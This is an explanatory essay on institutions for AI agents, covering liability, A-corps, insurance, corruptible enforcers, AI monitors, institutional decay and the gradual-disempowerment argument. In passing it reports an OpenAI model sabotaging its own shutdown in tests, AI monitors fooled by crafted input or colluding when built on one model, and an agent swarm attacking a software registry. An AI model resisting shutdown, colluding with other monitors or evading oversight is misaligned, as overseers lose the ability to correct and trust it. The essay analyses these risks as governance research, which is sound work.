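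A legislature could remove these limits and make owners pay for all the harm their agents cause. But if an owner cannot prevent a kind of harm, liability for it works like a tax on using agents. Owners will use fewer agents or choose safer ones, but they won't supervise them any better. Arbel and colleagues add that checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves. They compare an AI agent to a violent employee, whom the law punishes directly because his employer often cannot know what he is planning.

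American law is nevertheless moving towards holding owners responsible for their agents. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will ask whether the person or company that deployed an agent authorised what it did. A user's settings can show authorisation, and so can repeatedly letting the agent do something without objecting. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies screening software to employers, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

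Blaming the AI is also becoming a weaker defence. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut's new AI act prevents defendants from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), although Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a lighter disclosure rule. In a white paper summarised in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that courts can attribute an agent's conduct to the people behind it without a new theory of machine minds and without treating the agent as a legal person. They point out that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies.

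It is less clear which of those people should pay. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that could make both the builders of AI agents and the businesses that run them civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) contrasts the bill with a major provider's new contract terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms shift the incentive to prevent mistakes from the developer, who can change the model, to the customer, who can only decide how to use it.

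Registration also requires the agent to have an owner. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* A city's chatbot that gives wrong legal advice is like a small dog, whose owner pays for the damage. An open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and modified is more like a fox, which belongs to nobody. People tolerated foxes but killed wolves, which were dangerous and beyond anyone's control. If a dangerous agent has no owner, liability gives nobody an incentive to control it, so the authorities have to stop the agent itself.

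### An agent with its own property

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp, a company run by AIs and owned by people, partly for cases where the owner could not have prevented the harm. The program in charge holds a digital master key and can give other programs limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100 or to read a router's settings without changing them. Whatever a program does with such a permission counts as an act of the A-corp.

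If the A-corp causes harm, a court can seize its money, and without money the A-corp cannot buy the computing power its programs need to pursue any goal. The program with the key therefore has a reason to choose its helpers carefully. A-corps that choose badly lose their money and disappear. A court does not have to work out which copies share aims, because the programs have to decide whom to trust with the money.

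To deter, punishment has to reach whoever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment will deter Betty. If each is equally happy when either of them succeeds, a court has to punish both.

The scheme assumes that AI agents respond to the threat of losing resources. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. But it resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". An agent whose behavior depends this much on wording may not respond consistently to a fine.

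The A-corp can also be judgment-proof. Its owners would normally risk only what they had invested, which would give them a reason to keep little money in it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might withdraw everything and close the company. Business partners could refuse to deal with an A-corp that has too little money, but a pedestrian hit by its vehicle has no such choice. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that AI personhood could let companies escape liability while victims sue "assetless AI defendants". Courts can sometimes make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to do so readily. A legal minimum capital of 600 would also be enough to get the sensor fitted, as long as the owners couldn't withdraw it.

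### Compulsory insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance has to be compulsory, because a company that could never pay for a large accident has little reason to insure against one. Under compulsory insurance, the company pays for the risk every year through its premium.

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that the effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends on whether insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can, they will charge less for a boat with a sensor. If they can't, compulsory insurance can reduce safety. A company that owns 700 would fit the sensor if it had no insurance, but once it has to buy full cover at a flat price, the sensor saves it nothing. A minimum-asset rule may then work better. Either requirement may also keep out careful companies that lack the money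 to meet it.

AI agents could be easier to observe than human workers because their software can record everything they do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from agents' observed behaviour, the setting they work in and the customers they could harm. Insurers already sell policies for AI liability, according to *Acting with AI* (2026), but they have few past incidents to base prices on.

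Insurers' losses may also come all at once. An insurer of 1,000 boats with sensors expects claims of about 50,000 a year. If the boats' accidents are independent, actual claims will usually be close to that. If all the boats run the same software and one fault makes them all crash, the insurer could face claims of 1,000,000 in one year. An insurer with reserves of 200,000 would be judgment-proof too.

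If the owner is solvent and can control the agent, registration is probably enough. Compulsory insurance is more useful when owners have little money, as long as insurers can observe how careful owners are and do not cover too many copies of the same software. Legal personhood is worth its complexity mainly when the owner cannot control the agent, but it relies on an untested assumption about how agents respond to losses, and that assumption matters most in this case.

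### Who guards the guardians?

Liability works only if officials inspect honestly and collect what offenders owe. A captain whom the warden catches over the limit owes 600, so he would gladly pay a bribe of 300. If the warden accepts, the captain's expected loss from cheating falls to 60, the same as for an offender who owns only 300. If the authority doubled the fine to 1,200, a bribe of half that would again make cheating unprofitable. But the warden would then gain 600 from each bribe, so harsher fines require closer supervision of the officials who impose them. If his job is worth 2,000 to him, the chance of losing it must be at least 30 per cent to deter him, up from 15 per cent.

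Those supervisors may take bribes too. Hurwicz took the title of his lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought that hiring guards for wives was pointless because nobody could trust the guards. If every guardian needs another, the chain never ends. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought that reality lay between these views, and described several ways to end the chain:

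- Physical devices, such as spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, need no guard to enforce the rule.
- Some officials refuse to break the rules out of conviction and have enough power or respect to restrain others. Hurwicz called them "intervenors".
- Voters can remove supervisors who tolerate corruption, which gives even selfish supervisors a reason to control their staff.
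- Guardians can watch one another in a circle. One guards the treasure, another watches him, and a third watches the second and is watched by the first.

People can also enforce rules out of ambition rather than conviction. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who in turn passed a share to their own superiors. Senior judicial officials ended the practice with a sting operation that also helped their careers.

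The bribery in that agency shows the danger of a circle of guards. If all three take bribes, none gains by reporting the others. *Thoughts on Social Design* (Trockel and Haake, 2017) objects for a similar reason to the more lenient standard of enforcement, which expects people to obey only if others do. The paper argues that this standard fails when people coordinate on an illegal equilibrium that suits them better.

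### More newcomers than inspectors

Physical devices work best against large numbers, because spikes work as well on a thousand cars as on ten. The equivalent for an AI agent is a payment system that rejects any purchase above the agent's limit. It acts before the harm occurs, so it works however fast the agent is. But a payment limit blocks only the routes its designers thought of. Dickinson Wright describes a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a public software registry, that involved hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. The registry had to pause new sign-ups, which also shut out honest newcomers.

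If a thousand boats arrive and even an honest warden can still board only two a season, deterring a gain of 100 would take a fine of 50,000. Voters can remove officials who have neglected a problem for years, but elections are too slow to stop something like the stock-market crash of 2010, which automated trading probably made worse and which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Voters are more useful for deciding in advance what agents may do. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or let A-corps grow only as they build up a good record.

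A circle of guards can keep up if the number of guards grows with the number of newcomers. Arbel and colleagues would achieve this by requiring every business that deals with an AI agent to check the agent's credentials against a public registry, and by making businesses that fail to check share the liability. If the thousand boats sell to only five fish buyers, two inspections a season give each buyer a 40 per cent chance of being inspected. The buyers also have premises and money that a court can seize. Some buyers would rather skip checks that lose them business, so the authority still has to inspect them, but inspecting five buyers is a much smaller job than inspecting a thousand boats. Checks by these buyers do not help against a boat that sells elsewhere.

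### When AI systems enforce the rules

An AI system that examined every landing could also solve the problem of numbers. If it caught nine cheats in ten, a fine of about 112 would deter a gain of 100. The court could collect that whole fine from an offender who owns only 300, so the offender would no longer be judgment-proof in practice. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may be better than people at monitoring other agents that act very quickly or in complex ways, including some that may cheat in ways people cannot detect.

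An AI system that checks fish landings would have no use for a bribe, but its developers cannot be sure that it shares the authority's aims, as an official who follows the rules out of conviction does. A captain might find a way to fill in the landing form that makes the system overlook his extra fish. That trick would work at every landing until somebody noticed, whereas a bribed warden can let through only the boats he inspects himself. Having three AI guards check one another offers little protection if they run on the same model, because they will tend to make the same mistakes and may be able to collude.

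Voters can remove an official who bought a failing AI system, but only if they know it is failing. Hadfield and Koh note that regulators can test a finished car without seeing how it was made, whereas assessing a leading AI model also requires access to its training data and methods, which companies keep secret. Even if regulators have that access, companies may prepare for the tests, as banks do for official tests of their finances.

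The harbour authority could use a version of Hurwicz's sting instead. It could secretly arrange for a few boats to land too much fish and count how many the system reports. These landings would have to look like all the others, and the people who arrange them should not work for the system's supplier. If the system misses half of them, the authority knows that q is nearer 0.5 than 0.9 and the fine has to be at least 200.

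## How institutions wear out and how they are changed

An authority that tests its inspection system this way learns whether the catch limit deters cheating now. The answer may change in a few years even if no newcomer arrives, because a limit that works also changes the fishery.

Suppose an honest warden catches one cheat in five and the fine is 600, so a captain who cheats by fishing an extra night gains 100 and expects to lose 120. Because the captains comply, the stock recovers, and the gain from an extra night grows by 4 per cent a year. After four years it is 117 and every captain still complies. After five years it is 122 and cheating pays, although the rules, the fine and the patrols have not changed.

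Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, explain how institutions can cause their own decline in this way. They distinguish parameters, which come from outside the institution, from variables, which the institution determines. The world price of fish is a parameter, and whether captains comply is a variable. A quasi-parameter, such as the gain from cheating in this fishery, looks fixed in any one season, but the institution gradually changes it. Small changes do not affect what people do.

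An institution reinforces itself if these slow changes widen the range of situations in which people would comply, and undermines itself if they narrow it. In the first year, a 10 per cent rise in the price of fish would lift the gain from cheating to 110, and the captains would still comply. Four years later, the same rise would lift the gain to 129, and they would cheat. An observer would probably blame the price, although the limit would have survived the same rise in the first year.

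The authority could reverse the drift by taking away a cheat's fishing licence instead of charging a fixed fine. If a licence is worth 600 at first and gains 6 per cent a year as the stock recovers, then after ten years the expected penalty is 215 and the gain from cheating is 148. The penalty then exceeds the gain by 67, up from 20 at the start.

An institution can gain support while becoming less beneficial. Greif and Laitin give the example of state pensions, which help people live longer and give them less reason to have children to support them in old age. Each worker then has more pensioners to pay for, but a larger share of voters depends on pensions.

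### Venice and Genoa

Greif and Laitin's main example is a comparison of two medieval Italian ports. In both, powerful clans had agreed to cooperate so they could profit from overseas trade, but each might have gained by seizing the government.

Genoa's clans organised themselves into a commune around 1096 and ruled through elected consuls. They kept the peace by deterrence, as neither of the two main clans dared attack the other. A small model with invented numbers shows why this became harder as the city grew richer. Let V be the value of controlling Genoa, which the two clans share equally in peacetime, and suppose that an attack costs 20 and succeeds with probability p. Attacking pays if

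pV − 20 > V/2.

If the clans are equally strong, p is 0.5 and attacking is never worthwhile. If a temporary advantage raises p to 0.6 for one clan, attacking becomes worthwhile once V exceeds 200. The city can therefore survive such an advantage if V is 150, but not if it is 300.

From 1154, Emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy, which made fighting at home more dangerous for the Genoese. If this threat raises the cost of an attack in the model from 20 to 50, a clan with the same advantage attacks only when V exceeds 500. The clans cooperated, acquired trading posts overseas and made the city much richer. In 1164, civil wars in Germany drew the emperor away. The outside threat was now no greater than before 1154, when Genoa had been at peace, but the clans had more to fight over. A long civil war followed, with the worst fighting between 1189 and 1194.

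In 1194 the emperor needed Genoa's navy and pressed the city's clans to accept a new arrangement. Each year the clans hired an outsider, the podestà, who brought his own soldiers and judges to govern the city. He received his pay at the end of the year, and a clan that seized the city would have had no reason to pay him, so he had good reason to help its rivals resist.

This restored peace for a time, but each clan still wanted to be ready for war. The clans fortified their districts, taught their members to avenge insults and recruited supporters among the *popolo*, the residents outside the nobility. Families also joined larger alliances under a shared surname. By the fifteenth century, about thirty of these alliances dominated the city. Eventually a podestà could no longer keep the balance, and the system collapsed.

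Clans in Venice had also fought over the city's highest office, that of the doge. From 1032 advisory councils limited the doge's power, and from 1172 he could not act against their advice. To choose a new doge, the Great Council first drew thirty of its members by lot. Nine more rounds of lots and delegation followed before the candidate went to the assembly for approval. No committee could include two members of one family, and nobody could vote on a relative. The city also shared the profits of government among all the important clans.

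Each clan therefore stood to lose if another took over, so a would-be usurper expected to face all the others together. Soldiers and fortified houses were of little use against such a coalition. The clans invested less in them, which made the arrangement even safer.

The comparison covers only two cities, and they may have differed from the start. Greif and Laitin suggest that Venice had able leaders and a more equal distribution of wealth and military strength among its clans. Those advantages might explain part of its later stability as well as its better rules. The evidence that Genoa's institution wore out is stronger because it comes from a single city, which kept the peace without an outside threat before 1154 but not after 1164.

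### Why people go on obeying

Greif and Laitin give three reasons why people may keep to an old rule after conditions have changed.

The first is limited knowledge. A captain does not know the exact chance of inspection or what his colleagues would gain by cheating. He can infer from the limit what the others will probably do, and as long as they do it, he has no evidence that anything has changed. Attention is also limited, and few people recalculate their best course of action every day. Those who notice a change may also have reasons to keep it to themselves.

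The third reason is coordination. Even if all the captains know that a different practice has become possible, each has to guess what the others will do, and the most obvious guess is that they will follow the old rule. A captain may therefore do best by following it too.

The authority therefore sees full compliance in both the first year and the fourth, although the margin has shrunk from 20 to 3. To predict whether the limit will survive a shock, the authority should measure that margin. It could ask fish buyers what an extra night's catch would fetch and compare the answer with the expected fine.

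Some newcomers are less subject to these limits. Suppose cheating has been profitable since the fifth year, but habit still keeps the captains honest in the sixth. A company then buys a boat and uses software to calculate the gain from cheating, based on market prices and inspection records. It cheats immediately, and the captains learn from its example. Greif and Laitin describe a similar process in which people who know more about a situation reveal that the old behaviour is no longer worthwhile. The captains may blame the company for ruining a limit that would soon have failed anyway. But without the company, their habits might have given the authority another year or two to raise the fine.

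### Who may change which rule

Ostrom, who studied fisheries and pastures, distinguished three levels of rules. Rules at the second and third levels determine who can change the rules one level below.

| Level | What it settles | Example in the harbour | Who can change it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | What people may do from day to day | The catch limit | The captains' assembly, at its yearly meeting |
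| Collective-choice | Who makes the operational rules, and how | One vote per boat in the assembly | The harbour authority, after a year of consultation |
| Constitutional | Who decides how those rules are made | The law that set up the authority | Parliament, over several years |

Rules at the deeper levels change slowly so that people can rely on them. A captain who borrows money for a new boat needs to know that next month's meeting can't take away his vote. But slow change also means that the people who first notice a problem may not be able to make the right change themselves. If a factory ship stays outside the authority's waters, changing the catch limit won't stop it, and people at the harbour have to wait for Parliament to act.

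Participants may also adapt faster than the rules. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) observe in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers can change an AI system's behaviour in days, whereas people and institutions need weeks, months or years. If a loophole earns a boat 100 a week and the assembly meets once a year, the boat can earn up to 5,200 from the loophole before the captains close it.

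The assembly could let the warden ban a new practice for ninety days, after which the ban would lapse unless the captains confirmed it. The loophole would then earn perhaps 100 or 200. But the warden could misuse this power to keep out his friends' competitors, and even an honest warden would sometimes ban a useful invention. The automatic end date limits both harms.

### Rules that depend on each other

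Two rules are complementary if each works better when the other is in force. The economist Masahiko Aoki made institutional complementarity central to his comparisons of national economies. Suppose a harbour needs one rule for who may fish and another for how cheats are punished. The table gives invented values for the fishery's yearly earnings.

| | Cheats lose their neighbours' help | Cheats lose a deposit |
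|---|---|---|
| Only locals may fish | 300 | 280 |
| Anyone may fish | 120 | 340 |

The harbour starts with local fishers who refuse to help anyone who cheats. If it opens the fishery and changes nothing else, strangers who do not need their neighbours' help overfish, and earnings fall to 120. If it only introduces deposits, it pays for paperwork it does not need. Making both changes together raises earnings to 340, but a harbour that tries one amendment at a time and keeps only those that help will never reach that level.

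A reform can also fail because an earlier one removed something it needs. Greif and Laitin cite the political scientist Jonah Levy's research on France. According to that research, the state took more control of the economy and bypassed local business associations, which withered. When a left-wing government wanted to revive small and medium-sized firms from the bottom up in the 1980s, it found no organised local businesses to work with.

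### Four responses to newcomers

People who run an institution can exclude newcomers, admit them under a sponsor who is responsible for their conduct, amend the rule the newcomers break, or redesign the whole institution.

Genoa's noble clans kept the popolo out of government, but overseas trade was open to all residents, and the popolo had grown rich from it. They kept gaining money and organisation despite their exclusion from politics, and became strong enough to disrupt agreements among the clans. In 1339 a popular revolt made Simone Boccanegra the city's first doge. Exclusion is more likely to last if it also keeps newcomers from the resource that would make them powerful, as when a village denies outsiders the use of its pasture.

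Medieval towns admitted foreign merchants under the sponsorship of their home towns, a system Greif has described in other work. If a merchant defaulted on a debt in another town and his home court refused to compensate the creditor, the creditor's town could seize the goods of any merchant from the debtor's town. Home towns therefore had good reason to make their merchants pay, and strangers could trade on credit. But in Greif and Laitin's terms, the system undermined itself. Trade made towns larger and more numerous, so it became harder to check where a merchant came from and easier to lie about it. Merchants with good reputations also disliked paying for others' defaults. In 1275 an English statute forbade such seizures between English towns.

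American regulators amended a rule to add price bands after the stock-market crash of 2010, in which automated trading had played a part. The bands pause trading in a share if its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. On 24 August 2015 they caused more than a thousand pauses, many of them in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders found it hard to price a fund while trading in some of its shares was suspended, and some funds fell far below the value of what they owned. The amendment had limited extreme prices in single shares but disrupted the trading that keeps a fund's price in line with the value of its shares, and the exchanges had to revise it.

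The system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals is a good example of redesign. It began in the 1950s, when nearly all applicants were looking for one job each. As more women became doctors, more couples wanted two jobs in the same city, and many arranged jobs outside the system. An amendment let couples rank pairs of jobs, but the old matching procedure had not been designed for such rankings. The economist Alvin Roth and the programmer Elliott Peranson designed a new one, first used in 1998. An outcome is stable if no applicants and hospitals would prefer each other to their assignments. When couples take part, a stable outcome may not exist, but in tests on earlier years' data the new procedure found one every time. The redesign kept the central deadline and the ranked lists, so doctors and hospitals had little to relearn.

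Greif and Laitin would expect that. They argue that people usually build new institutions by changing or adding to parts of old ones, because existing beliefs and norms do not disappear when a rule fails.

### Newcomers who help to write the rules

Newcomers may also gain a say in the rules. The economists Diego Puga and Daniel Trefler argue that long-distance trade enriched a new group of merchants in Venice, who used their wealth to demand limits on the doge's power. From 1297, a group of the richest families made membership of the Great Council in effect hereditary, and they later restricted access to the most profitable trade. Venice's rules had kept any one clan from dominating the city, but they did not stop leading families from shutting out the next generation of newcomers.

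A participant can also influence rules without a vote. Suppose the harbour lets a program set the yearly price of a berth. The price is 0.7, and the program lowers it by 0.1 whenever the only interested company refuses to pay. The berth is worth 0.8 a year to the company, so if only one year mattered, it would do best to accept any price below that. But if it weights each year's gain at 0.9 of the year before, accepting 0.7 every year is worth 1.0 in total, whereas refusing once and then paying 0.6 every year is worth 1.8. The company therefore pretends the berth is worth less to it to change next year's rule. The authority could prevent this by basing the price on those of other berths, or by fixing it for many years.

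In *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, a 2026 opinion article for United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala expects such influence to grow. AI systems can now search millions of possible rules for an auction or a market, and AI agents take part in the markets that result. Marwala wants every large automated market to be stress-tested before it opens and to have a named regulator who can withdraw it. These measures address faults that appear in testing or soon afterwards, but they offer less protection against participants who gradually teach the system to favour them.

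### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

AI systems could weaken institutions on a much larger scale if they replaced people in most kinds of work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future this way even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
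2. People keep these systems in line openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble spreads between systems. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.
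6. If all these systems drift together, people may end up unable to influence what happens or even to secure what they need to live.

Much of the argument depends on the second step. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated. It also needs human soldiers and officials, who may refuse to carry out a cruel order. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the need for people is a quasi-parameter. Institutions that encourage growth also encourage the inventions that reduce this need, but for a long time nobody's behaviour has to change.

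*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with countries that depend mainly on oil. Governments there can raise money without their citizens' work, so they have less reason to look after those citizens. The paper overstates the comparison by saying that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both governments share much of their oil income with citizens. But those citizens have little say in government, which fits the argument better. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which supports the paper's recommendation that governments tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

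### Objections and replies

The best-known objection is that some people will still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Their AI advisers can invest it for them, and governments can tax any income that AI systems do earn. On this view, most people might lose power to a small elite, but humanity as a whole would not. The notes estimate that it is about a tenth as likely that everyone loses power, even with AI systems that do what people want, as it is that there will be either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

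Defenders of the argument reply that property and taxes both depend on the state. A worker who loses his savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments cannot, so the investor depends more on a government that needs him less. This reply seems strong for ordinary shareholders, but it is weaker for the few people who run the government and the largest companies.

One question in the notes is why those few would let competition push them aside, since there are not many of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and honest AI advisers could warn them. Defenders answer that formal power can become empty, as it did for British kings, in whose name the state still acts. But kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I was executed and James II lost his throne after conflicts with Parliament, so the example also suggests that rulers who are losing power will fight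 to keep it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of this point, objecting that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that slows it, such as protest, political movements and conflict. People respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so a serious confrontation could come early. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Jedlička presents his historical comparisons as illustrations of possible paths, not predictions.

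Another option in the notes is to wait. If the process is gradual, people will understand it better once it has begun, and AI can help them respond. This is less reassuring under Greif and Laitin's theory, in which institutions can look healthy while the conditions that support them weaken. Governments could guard against that by measuring those conditions directly, for example by tracking the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Kulveit and colleagues recommend monitoring of this general kind. They also recommend limiting AI's influence and using AI delegates to represent people's interests. Delegates would help less if companies and governments could afford much more capable ones.

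Another objection is that laws will protect people whatever AI systems want. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) replies with a condition much like the fishery's. Let D be what AI systems would lose without human cooperation, C what a conflict would cost them, and h the share of resources that people need. Protective institutions last without outside enforcement only while

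D + C > h.

If people need h = 10, and AI systems would lose D = 6 without people's cooperation and 8 in a conflict, the total loss is 14 and the institutions hold. If AI systems come to need people so little that D falls to 1, the total is 9 and the institutions fail. Growth might make h a negligible share of the economy, but people will always need some land, food and energy, and those resources may become more valuable to AI systems too.

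The paper accepts that laws could still protect people who had lost their leverage if somebody enforced those laws. That protection would depend on what the enforcer wanted, which is again Hurwicz's problem of who guards the guardians. The condition also treats AI systems as a side with its own interests. If they reliably did what their owners wanted, the same comparison would apply between the owners and everyone else, and power would probably still become concentrated.

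### New institutions or piecemeal repair

Törnberg, whose proposals for reviewing AI-written research came up earlier, thinks institutions for AI agents need deliberate design. He derives seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to science.

| Principle | What it would mean for research by AI agents |
|---|---|
| Those who use a shared resource contribute to it | Operators review papers to earn the right to submit them |
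| Those in authority answer for their decisions | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
| Different functions stay separate | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, and others decide how much attention it deserves |
| Judgements are independent | Reviewers come from different operators and do not see each other's assessments first |
| The institution rewards criticism | Publication is provisional, and agents earn credit for replication |
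| People set the direction | People choose the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| The institution learns | Its managers compare rules in experiments and revise them |

Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers that applies five of these principles. Its rules are in a document that software can read, and it publishes a log of what participants and editors do. He has not yet reported results, and he acknowledges that principles drawn from human institutions may not work for AI agents. Rules that reward past performance, for example, could encourage editors to conform or give established ones too much power.

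The alternative is to let existing law and markets adapt as problems appear. Gervais and Nay argue that courts can handle liability involving AI agents by extending what they already do with companies. Some journals have responded to the flood of manuscripts by adding a quota or a fee to their existing rules. Such changes require few resources, people already accept the bodies that make them, and a bad one is fairly easy to reverse.

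Piecemeal repair is difficult when two rules have to change together, as in the harbour with deposits and open entry. It also requires somebody to notice the problem in time and have the power to fix it. Deliberate design can deal with several rules at once, but a designer who starts over may discard a custom without knowing what depended on it.

Törnberg's proposed experiments could help either approach. Researchers would give matched groups of AI agents the same tasks under different rules, and vary several rules at once to see how the rules interact. A harbour could test deposits and open entry separately and together before adopting either. The results would apply only to agents like those in the trial. People would still have to decide whether the goal was to earn more from the fishery or to protect the livelihoods of those already fishing there.
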